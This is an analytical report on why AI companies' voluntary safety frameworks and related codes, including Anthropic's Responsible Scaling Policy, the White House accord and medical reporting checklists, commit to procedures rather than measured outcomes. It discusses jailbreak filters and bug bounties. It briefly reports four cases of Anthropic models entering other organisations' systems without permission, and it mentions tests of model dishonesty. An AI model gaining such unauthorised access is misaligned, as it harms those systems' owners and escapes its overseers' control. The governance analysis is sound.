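# Why voluntary safety frameworks specify procedures but rarely measure outcomes

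## What is a voluntary safety framework, and what counts as an outcome?

A voluntary safety framework is a document in which an AI company says how it will assess and manage severe risks from its models, such as help with making weapons or breaking into computer networks. It is a recent kind of voluntary code, a set of rules that an organisation chooses to adopt. Most codes commit their members to steps such as assessing a risk, appointing someone to answer for it, keeping records and publishing a report. Far fewer specify a result that those steps must achieve, so a company can complete every step without reducing the risk.

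AI companies mostly write and enforce their own safety frameworks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. In April 2026 it issued version 3.1, which more clearly defined one danger level that readers had found vague. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists further changes, including an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. The company made these changes on its own authority, though outsiders have some part in the checking. According to the news summary *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports*, version 3.0 commits the company to a risk report every three to six months and to outside expert review under certain conditions.

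*Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* (Wijen, 2014) describes how companies and campaigning organisations together negotiate many of the sustainability standards behind labels on timber, fish and coffee, with each side's influence in proportion to its bargaining power. Firms then sign up if they expect the benefits to outweigh the costs of certification and of changing how they work.

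Four fields have enough experience with such codes to compare. AI companies have safety frameworks. In research publishing, journals tell authors to register trials in advance, declare financial interests or share data, and editors can hold back a paper that doesn't comply. In corporate social responsibility, companies make promises about working conditions and pollution in their own plants and their suppliers'. In industry self-regulation, a trade association writes safety rules for its members, as chemical makers did with their Responsible Care programme, and can in principle expel a member that ignores them.

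### From procedure to consequence

Five links connect what a code requires with what it is for.

| Link | Meaning | Example: biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | A step the organisation promises to take | The company tests whether its model helps people make such weapons |
| Output | The direct product of a procedure | A public test report; a working filter |
| Proxy | A measurable quantity that stands in for an outcome nobody can observe directly or in time | The share of dangerous requests that the filter misses |
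| Outcome | The change in the world that the code exists to bring about | Nobody comes to harm from a weapon the model helped to make |
| Consequence | What happens to an organisation that breaks the code or misses the outcome | A halted release, a fine, expulsion |

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests it against capability thresholds, levels of ability at which its framework calls for stronger safeguards, and publishes the results. Its *System Card* (2026) for September covers one model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic judged that the model had reached the CB-1 threshold, meaning it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but not CB-2, the level at which it could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. The company held this judgment "with some uncertainty". It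 released Fable to the general public with biological filters and limited direct access to Mythos, which has looser safeguards, to vetted users. In November, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gave the safeguards in biology and cybersecurity as the reason Anthropic can offer the next version of Fable to everyone. The decision to release therefore relies on an output, the filter, and on how well it works.

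A filter can err by stopping a harmless question or by letting a dangerous one through. When a question triggers Fable 5's biology filter, the system switches to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut these switches by about 85%, which should mean fewer interruptions for people with everyday questions about symptoms or lab results. At the launch in June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) had put the share of sessions that triggered any safeguard at under 5%. Both figures measure how often the filters interrupt people, but a proxy for harm would have to count the dangerous questions that the filters let through.

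A figure from cybersecurity comes closer to that. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new filter in Fable 5 blocks one particular jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, in over 99% of cases. Suppose each attempt had a 1% chance of success, independently of the others. Someone who tried a hundred times would then get through at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and other jailbreaks exist, but a person who gets an answer still has to do something harmful with it. The block rate could therefore overstate or understate the system's safety, and we can't tell which from the rate alone.

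The outcome itself, that nobody is harmed, is even harder to measure, because attacks of this kind are so rare that a year without one proves little. A framework with a single signatory has no association that could expel the company, and only a court or regulator could impose a fine. The company can still tie consequences to test results by committing to add safeguards or delay release if a model crosses a threshold. That commitment binds the company only to the extent that other people can tell when a model has crossed the threshold.

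Mowshowitz (2026) makes a fair complaint about this in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the November release. Anthropic gave teams of experts Mythos 5.2 and 16 hours for a demanding scientific task. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5, although no report scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model remained below CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed, but asked what higher number would have changed that conclusion. Without that number, outsiders can't predict the decision from the measurements.

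Most codes require only an output, so an organisation has met its commitment once the report, certificate or safeguard exists. Some codes also set requirements for results. Wijen contrasts ISO 14000, a family of environmental management standards that deals with improvements in a firm's processes, with the Forest Stewardship Council and the Marine Stewardship Council, which set absolute performance requirements for timber and sea fish. Voluntary codes can evidently specify results, at least where there is something an inspector can count.

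Disclosure counts as a procedure, though people often treat it as an achievement in itself. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) classifies disclosure by the purpose of the rule that requires it. If the rule exists to inform the public, as a labelling law does, disclosure can achieve that goal. If the rule exists to make managers more aware of the harm their firm does, so that they change course, disclosure is only an elementary form of planning. Safety codes mostly have this second purpose, so publishing is a procedure and the published report is an output, even when it contains figures on outcomes. For example, publishing an accident rate does not commit a company to keeping the rate below any particular level.

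### Two gaps

A code can fail because the organisation does not follow it, or because following it does no good. Sociologists described the first problem long before they named the second. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) asked why so many schools, hospitals and firms have official structures that bear little relation to their daily work. They argued that organisations adopt the rules and departments society regards as proper because doing so brings legitimacy. But general rules fit particular cases badly, and enforcing them strictly would only expose the organisation's inconsistencies. Managers therefore leave the work to professionals, keep the goals vague and treat inspection as a formality, a pattern Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.

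*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes two forms of decoupling: a policy–practice gap, where an organisation adopts a rule but does not follow it, and a means–ends gap, where it follows the rule but does not achieve the intended outcome. Because growing demands for accountability and transparency push organisations to follow their policies, Bromley and Powell expect the means–ends gap to be the more common form now, and the more consequential. Organisations that monitor activities with an unclear link to the goal build increasingly complex internal structures, keep reforming themselves and often divert resources from the goal itself. Anthropic's string of revisions in 2026 would fit that description, but it would equally fit a company that was learning about a new risk, and we cannot tell which explanation is right from the revisions alone.

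One of Meyer and Rowan's own examples already fits the means–ends gap. "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients," they wrote. A hospital that treats every patient by the accepted method has no policy–practice gap, but Meyer and Rowan thought that hospitals tried to ignore their cure rates.

Real cases aren't always easy to sort. *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations* (Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong, 2022) gives two examples of a means–ends gap from earlier research. In one, the partners in a research consortium put substantial resources into a joint project but missed its goal. In the other, the British police adopted part-time working, but the number of part-time posts barely rose. The consortium example is convincing, but the police example is less so because a small rise in posts could also mean that units never really carried out the policy.

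Wijen expects means–ends gaps in fields he calls opaque, where outsiders struggle to see what organisations do, trace what causes what, and measure the results. He also argues that closing the gap between a code's rules and its members' practice can widen the gap between that practice and its intended results. To stop members from signing up in name only, a code's designers write concrete, uniform rules, back them with strong incentives and spread "best practices". But uniform rules don't suit every member's circumstances, and members who concentrate on compliance stop looking for what would work for them. If Wijen is right, a stricter code could improve compliance while making results worse.

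A compliance audit can reveal a policy–practice gap but not a means–ends gap, because it only compares what the organisation did with what the code requires. An auditor could confirm that Anthropic ran its biological tests, published the results and kept the filter switched on. The audit would find full compliance whether the filter had stopped several would-be attackers or none, and even if they had all moved to another company's model. Finding a means–ends gap requires measuring the outcome, or a proxy that tracks it, and then estimating what would have happened without the code. An auditor can miss even a policy–practice gap if the inspection is as ceremonial as Meyer and Rowan describe.

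Scholars of corporate responsibility have also overlooked outcomes. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) urges them to shift from studying whether companies carry out their programmes to studying how those programmes affect the environment and society.

### Three kinds of rule

Governments face the same choice between steps and results. Coglianese and Lazer classify government rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they apply. A technology-based rule applies when the firm acts, and prescribes the equipment or method. A performance-based rule sets the result, such as a limit on workers' exposure to a chemical, and lets the firm choose the method. A management-based rule applies at the planning stage. It requires the firm to study its hazards and plan how to control them, but prescribes neither the method nor the result. For biological misuse of an AI model, a technology-based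 rule would prescribe a particular filter, a performance-based rule would cap the share of dangerous requests that get through, and a management-based rule would require the company to assess the danger and write a plan.

The US Department of Agriculture's 1996 food safety rule for meat and poultry plants is an example of a management-based rule. It required plants to identify the hazards at every stage of processing, find the points where they can control them, and set a limit for each point. Plants must also check that they stay within the limits, correct any breach and keep records. They choose the limits themselves, much as an AI company chooses its own capability thresholds. But government inspectors can read the plans and records and take samples, and the department also added performance standards for *E. coli* and *Salmonella*.

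The choice of rule depends above all on whether the regulator can measure the result at a reasonable cost. If it can, Coglianese and Lazer favour performance-based rules, which let firms find the cheapest way to comply. The regulator can also measure a proxy that tracks the result closely. For example, it can calculate a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from the plant's inputs instead of measuring them at the chimney. The choice also depends on how similar firms are and how much they change over time. If they run similar operations on stable technology, the regulator can find a good method and require all of them to use it. The case for management-based rules is strongest when results are hard to measure and firms differ or change quickly.

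Advanced AI seems to fit that last description, because its harms are hard to measure and new models come out often. Anthropic alone released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. A sensible legislator might well require plans from AI companies too, so the emphasis on procedure doesn't prove bad faith.

Coglianese and Lazer's case for planning rules assumes, however, that someone enforces them when the firm's own interest isn't enough to make it comply. In their model, planning costs the firm *C*, and carrying out the plan brings a net payoff *M*, which the firm learns only after planning. Left to itself, the firm plans if the expected payoff *E(M)* exceeds *C*, and carries out the plan if *M* turns out positive. A voluntary code is enough when both conditions hold. If planning looks too expensive but *M* would turn out positive, the state need only compel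 the planning. If the firm would plan anyway but *M* turns out negative, the state has to compel the follow-through. Coglianese and Lazer think that neither condition probably holds in the most common situation, so the state must compel both planning and follow-through.

Massachusetts's Toxic Use Reduction Act requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but doesn't require them to carry out the plan. In a survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. That is encouraging about the gap between policy and practice, but it doesn't measure how much the firms' use of the chemicals fell.

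Forcing firms to act on what they find can discourage them from looking. In Coglianese and Lazer's example, a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a saving of $1 million, so it expects to gain $100,000 and will plan if planning costs less than that. If there is also a 10% chance that the plan will reveal a measure that benefits only the public, and the regulator would force the firm to spend $2 million on it, the firm expects to lose $100,000 and would rather not plan. An AI company could likewise be tempted to skip a test whose result might oblige it to hold back a model.

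A voluntary code avoids this problem by not compelling firms, but this also removes most of the pressure to carry out a plan that costs the firm money. Coglianese and Lazer warn that some firms will then adopt a programme merely as public relations. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, conclude that management-based strategies can do some good for the environment, but that the gains are unlikely to be large or reliable enough for society to depend mainly on these strategies.

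## What do AI companies' safety frameworks commit them to?

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts twelve companies that did so and six, including Mistral and Zhipu, that did not. The frameworks have different names but largely similar contents. A company chooses which risks to monitor and sets capability thresholds for them. It then promises tests and safeguards, explains who will decide about a release, and commits to publishing its findings and keeping the framework up to date.

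Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, has clauses on all of these. OpenAI's document is called the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. Stelling and colleagues quote both as they stood before February 2026, and either company may have changed the wording since.

### Risk categories and capability thresholds

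Anthropic sets thresholds for four dangers: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and the automation of AI research. It has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, although it runs filters against them. Google DeepMind was the only one of the twelve to cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and automated AI research together.

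OpenAI published a test for deciding which risks to track, which required a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. A danger that nobody can measure fails that test, however serious it is. None of the twelve companies committed to a process for finding kinds of risk not already on its list.

A company that names a risk commits to very little unless it also sets a threshold. The threshold is only a proxy for danger. Crossing it requires the company to take a step, such as a new analysis, but the framework doesn't limit how much harm may follow.

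The most exact threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns automated research. The company will treat it as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, provided that automation is plausibly a large part of the cause and progress is on course to accelerate further. The normal rate is the fastest progress Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

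Progress compounds, so doubling its rate squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and a threefold improvement in algorithms, for a ninefold gain. At twice that rate, two years of progress happen in one, so the gain is 81-fold (9 × 9).

Even this threshold is open to interpretation. In July Anthropic decided that it would not be met if AI tools sped research up enormously but other sources of progress dried up, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold is meant for the start of runaway acceleration, but admitted that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's private data, assessed the company's July models in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risks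 from the models were low but, unlike Anthropic, thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

OpenAI's equivalent threshold was an improvement as large as the one from its o1 model to o3, achieved in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024 and sustained for several months. Google DeepMind tied its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining those terms, and described its thresholds for misaligned models, which pursue goals of their own, as illustrations. Most of the twelve companies gave few or no numbers and used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without explaining how much uplift is meaningful.

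### Evaluations and safeguards

In October 2024, Anthropic dropped its prespecified tests, along with rules on how much computing power to spend drawing out a model's abilities and on keeping a sixfold safety margin. It promised instead to make a positive case that each model was far enough from the thresholds. The company argued that fixed tests might miss new dangers, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

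Those are good reasons, but they leave the company free to choose both the test and the pass mark. Anthropic keeps this freedom in Version 3.4, on the grounds that it cannot yet say in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The policy therefore doesn't specify what number would have changed the verdict on the novel-weapons test, which is what Mowshowitz asked.

Anthropic's policy comes closest to specifying a real-world outcome in its provisions on safeguards. One column lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and another lists what it recommends to the whole industry. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that each developer make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the product or by stealing the model.

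The commitments in Anthropic's own column are about outputs. The company will keep filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, which screen questions and answers for dangerous content. It will also control who gets exemptions and pay outsiders to find weaknesses. It also expects to meet the industry standard for these weapons, but does not guarantee it.

The recommendations for the industry and Anthropic's own plans differ more as the danger grows. For novel weapons, the industry recommendation is protection that even well-funded teams would be unlikely to get around, with security roughly at level 4 on a scale from the research institute RAND. Anthropic's own plan is to extend its existing protections to more uses of the model and to send policymakers recommendations about the most worrying threats. Even the industry recommendation calls for an argument that the standard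 is met, which someone has to judge. Anthropic would like third parties to do this, preferably under regulation, but for now its own executives make the final decision about its models.

Over its first two and a half years, Anthropic's policy went through something like all three of Coglianese and Lazer's types of rule. Early versions listed specific controls, as a technology-based rule would, but Anthropic found that doing this for future models was too rigid. Version 2.0 replaced many of these controls with the standard that attackers with realistic resources should be "highly unlikely" to consistently get seriously dangerous help. This resembled a performance-based rule, though without a numerical threshold. Since version 3.0, the policy has mainly required analysis and argument, as a management-based rule does.

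OpenAI set separate targets for resisting jailbreaks, monitoring use and restricting access to vetted people, but it listed only "potential" safeguards for meeting them. Google DeepMind likewise listed measures that it "may include". It was more definite about theft of model weights, matching RAND security levels to its thresholds and giving a reason for each.

None of the twelve companies sets a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Numerical limits are rare for other risks too, though xAI sets one for how often a model may be dishonest in one test. Anthropic reports a block rate for its jailbreak filter, but its policy doesn't commit it to that rate or any other.

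Anthropic has set itself at least one measurable goal elsewhere, in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of targets for improving its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company committed in February 2026 to building an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological filters. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the jailbreaks they find. Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and declared the goal met on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it ran between April and September.

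This goal has a result, a comparison and a date, so an outsider with the data could check it. It is still a proxy, because beating the bounty hunters doesn't show how many jailbreaks remain. Anthropic also wrote the goal, judged the result, and describes its roadmap targets as "not hard commitments". But the example suggests that a company can promise more than a procedural step.

### Decisions, publication and revision

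At Anthropic, staff experts draft a risk report and colleagues look for its weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and release. Afterwards, they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, what they have decided. The board and the trust need to approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose.

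All of this is procedure, and a bad test result does not automatically oblige the chief executive to stop. Earlier versions came closer to requiring that. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0 replaced this with conditional promises because Anthropic feared that pausing alone would let less careful rivals set the pace of AI development.

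Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model but cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when every competitor at that level can make such an argument and Anthropic's own precautions fall short of theirs. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. It remains free to pause at other times. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at its highest capability level, but didn't say what would happen to models it had already released.

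Anthropic's publication rules are more demanding. Its regular risk reports must each cover the company's test results, its safeguards and how well they work, the remaining risk, and why the company thinks the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic must disclose when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rival models are just as dangerous. After describing a safeguard, it must either keep to the description or report noteworthy changes. The report is an output, but it would give outsiders much of the information they need to question a decision.

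Anthropic must get outside review of these reports only when a model has crossed the automated research threshold and the company has removed so much from the public version that a reader couldn't judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for a review at any time. Reviewers may comment on the overall level of risk as well as on the paperwork, so they could find a gap between the company's procedures and their results. Anthropic could remove non-public information from METR's review, but as a further safeguard, METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so.

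A different outside body checks roughly once a year whether Anthropic has kept its main procedural commitments. The policy limits this check to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so, like most compliance audits, it doesn't assess whether the procedures work.

Anthropic can also change its promises. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a revision, the board approves it after consulting the trust, and the company publishes it no later than the day it takes effect, with no notice period required. Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The last version guarantees access to unredacted risk reports for at least 200 employees, where the guarantee had previously covered all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic cited the sensitivity of some material and the company's growth.

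The change log at least lets outsiders see what changed. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 did not. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds in cybersecurity tests. They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation.

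### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria are adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and fall into four equally weighted groups. On each criterion, a framework could score from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and "we may" earned less than "we will". Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

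| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Median of 12 | Best clauses combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% | 22% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 21% | 28% | 21% | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 41% | 38% | 27% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 12% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 20% | 18% | 54% |

The last column shows scores for a hypothetical framework that combines the highest-scoring clause on every criterion. It scores highest on governance, such as appointing a risk officer, involving auditors and reporting to the board. It scores lowest on analysis and evaluation, where a company would have to specify how much risk it accepts and how well its safeguards must work. Even the best available clauses therefore specify procedures better than results. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can copy governance from older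 industries, whereas methods for analysing AI risk are still being developed.

Anthropic's first place also depends on governance. If we average only the other three groups, OpenAI leads by about 33% to 29%.

Every company scored below 25% on setting a risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept. Meta scored highest with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI used a limit of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Neither stated how likely such an event could be before the company would stop, so both definitions are compatible with accepting a yearly chance of one in ten or one in ten thousand.

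The study scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, so the 34% does not apply to version 3.4. The newer version might gain points for its risk reports and lose some for its weaker pause commitment, but finding its total would require rescoring the whole document.

A more basic limit is that the study scores what companies have written rather than what they do. A careful company with a brief framework can score below a careless one with a long framework. The score also doesn't measure whether a promised process is any good, so a company can earn credit for a threshold that it has set too high to catch a dangerous model.

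The ranking also calls for some caution. Siméon Campos, one of the study's authors, led the earlier paper that the benchmark comes from, and SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. AI Lab Watch, which assesses a wider range of safety practices, scores Google DeepMind well above Meta, while SaferAI scores Meta one point higher. The finding about risk tolerance is less open to dispute, since anyone can check whether a framework contains a probability.

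### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), it describes four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, a team to check that the monitoring works, an independent auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the other three. Trump called the accord morally binding, but Duball found no announced means of enforcing it (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

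The wording is weak even for a voluntary code. Connor Martin, who used to negotiate binding security agreements with companies for the US Treasury, discusses the pact in the Council on Foreign Relations commentary *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. He points out that the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" put the four layers in place. They use "will" at the end, when they promise to meet regularly and establish standards.

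According to the text in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, companies should ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", the one phrase that describes an outcome. People can count the break-ins they detect. Anthropic had already reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission. The signatories could have agreed to publish such a count each quarter, or set a target of zero.

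At a meeting on 3 December, the companies reached a different agreement with the administration's AI task force, setting dates for five commitments. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. They are sorted below using the terms from the start of the comparison.

| Deadline | Commitment | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Procedure | The company appoints people |
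| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Procedure | The company signs a contract; the audit comes later |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Output | The company produces a plan |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Output | The company produces a set of rules |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | Procedure | The directors meet |

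None of the five is an outcome, so a company could meet every deadline in a month when its models broke into more systems than ever, or miss them all in a month with no incidents.

The internal standards have the most potential for measuring outcomes, because they could state how quickly staff must detect an unauthorised connection, or what share of such connections the controls must block. The auditor could then measure performance against those targets. But the companies write the standards themselves. The controls are also supposed to monitor models in certain "critical areas", which are not yet fully defined, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the meeting.

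The auditor's task is also narrow. Under the accord, it assesses whether controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", so a filter intended to catch only the crudest attacks passes if it catches them. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The commitment to a board review is even looser. The companies "will aim to" hold the meeting by the end of January, according to the White House, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

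These deadlines could still be useful. A company has to build a monitoring system before it can count what the system detects, and several of the companies' frameworks described little independent oversight. In the SaferAI study, seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. The dates also make it easy to check whether each company has taken the promised steps.

### What the law adds

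The accord leaves open the possibility that its measures will become law. Three legal regimes already address safety frameworks, and according to GovAI, the companies' own documents were a foundation for all three. Legislators mostly made existing voluntary practice mandatory.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risk, including risk from models it uses only internally. The law lists the topics the framework must cover, but the company chooses the thresholds, tests and safeguards. Breaking its framework can cost a company up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues warn that what counts as a violation remains unclear.

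This gives a company's promises a consequence they lacked before, and makes a precise promise riskier to write than a vague one. A court could verify that a company had broken a promise to keep jailbreaks below 1%, but it would be much harder to prove that a company had broken a promise of "appropriate" safeguards.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the best-known safety framework, is voluntary. The company deals with legal requirements separately, in a Frontier Compliance Framework published in December 2025. Stelling and colleagues judged the compliance framework less comprehensive than the version of the policy they scored. Anthropic may therefore face no fine under the California law for breaking a promise that appears only in the policy.

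New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows the same pattern. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The incident reports come closer to measuring outcomes than a framework does, since they concern things that have gone wrong, but the law sets no limit on how many incidents a company may have.

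The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. A company can demonstrate compliance by signing the Code of Practice, which requires signatories to send the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. Penalties can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Council on Foreign Relations' commentary puts Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $4.6 billion, so 3% would be $138 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

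The Code also comes closest to requiring results. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers, set criteria for which risks they will accept, and proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. These requirements are close to the risk tolerance that SaferAI looked for and mostly did not find. Companies still set the tiers and judge the risks themselves, but the AI Office receives their frameworks and can challenge criteria it considers too lax.

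## Have disclosure rules in research publishing changed research?

Medical journals adopted voluntary codes long before AI companies did, so researchers have had time to test them. The codes' intended outcome is research that readers can rely on. That is hard to measure, so researchers mostly check outputs instead, such as whether a paper contains a required statement and whether the statement is true.

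### What the codes require

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) consists mainly of the editors of 17 journals, but many other journals follow its recommendations. It advises editors to publish a clinical trial only if the researchers had entered it in a public register by the time the first participant consented. According to Enago's *ICMJE 2026 Revised Recommendations*, the committee also encourages editors to check the entry. Registration creates a dated record of a trial's endpoints, the measurements by which the researchers will judge the treatment. Authors must also declare their financial interests.

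Researchers who don't register a trial may be unable to publish it in a good journal, but a journal that ignores the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) loses very little. ICMJE used to list the journals that said they followed its recommendations. It dropped the list in April 2025 because many of those journals did not follow them and ICMJE had no way to check.

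CONSORT, for randomised trials, and ARRIVE, for animal experiments, are checklists of what a paper should report, such as how the researchers assigned patients or animals to groups. Each journal decides what to do about a paper that leaves items out. ICMJE (2026) tells authors to send in checklists "if they are requested". The Transparency and Openness Promotion (TOP) guidelines cover practices such as sharing data. Mellor, Corker and Stewart describe three levels in the 2025 version: authors disclose whether they followed the practice, they share and cite the material, or the journal requires certification. A journal that adopts the guidelines therefore also chooses how much to check.

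The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) advises editors and publishers on misconduct. COPE's *Cooperation between research institutions and journals on research integrity* (2024) makes institutions responsible for their researchers' conduct and journals responsible for the published record. COPE itself does not investigate. In a background note to its new sanctions process, COPE (2019) admitted that the lack of "any defined enforcement mechanism" had often frustrated its work on complaints. It can now act against members who refuse to follow its principles, but *A failure to COPE*, published in University Affairs, argues that a membership body's first loyalty is to its members.

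The newest disclosure rules concern AI. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) covers the policies of 5,114 leading journals as of January 2025. Of these journals, 3,556 required authors to disclose their use of AI in writing, 27 banned it, 2 allowed it without disclosure, and the rest had no policy that He and Bu could find.

### Checklists

The best-designed test of a checklist found almost no effect. Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, randomly divided 1,689 animal studies submitted to the journal PLOS ONE into two groups. For one group, the journal asked authors to complete the ARRIVE checklist and give the page number for each item. The other group went through the usual process. Authors, editors and reviewers didn't know about the experiment. The journal accepted 672 of the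 papers, and trained assessors scored them on 38 items without knowing which group each came from.

No paper in either group reported every item. The median paper covered 36.8% of the relevant items without the checklist and 39.5% with it. The only improvement larger than chance could explain was in the share of papers describing how the animals were kept, including their food, light and temperature, which rose from 52% to 74%. The share reporting whether the people assessing the results knew which animals had received the treatment stayed at 19%.

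The checklist may have helped a little. The researchers designed the trial to detect large improvements, such as a rise from 30% to 50% on a single item, so it could easily have missed small ones. The checklist group did at least slightly better on 29 of the 38 items. In an unplanned analysis, 42% of papers in the checklist group stated whether animals were assigned at random, compared with 29% in the group without it.

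These are still poor results for a procedure that authors mostly followed. In the checklist group, 301 of the 332 accepted papers came with a completed form, but nobody at the journal compared the forms with the papers. This is a small example of the means–ends gap. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* found a similar problem in 250 animal studies from 2018. Eighteen included a statement that they complied with ARRIVE, but none of them fully did.

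The evidence on CONSORT is more favourable but weaker. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Journals that endorsed CONSORT reported trials more completely than other journals on 25 of 27 measures, and the difference was statistically significant on five. For example, their papers were 81% more likely to explain how the researchers had kept the next patient's treatment secret from the staff enrolling patients. Staff who know the next treatment can steer healthier patients towards the treatment they favour.

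None of the 50 evaluations was a randomised experiment, so the review cannot rule out self-selection. Journals with careful editors may be more likely to endorse CONSORT, and their papers might have been more complete anyway. Three of the review's five authors also lead the group that produces CONSORT. The review counted journals as endorsing CONSORT even if they had only published an editorial in favour of it, so the comparison may understate the effect a strictly enforced checklist could have.

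A paper can also satisfy the checklist while describing a badly run trial, for example by reporting that staff knew which treatment the next patient would get.

### Registration

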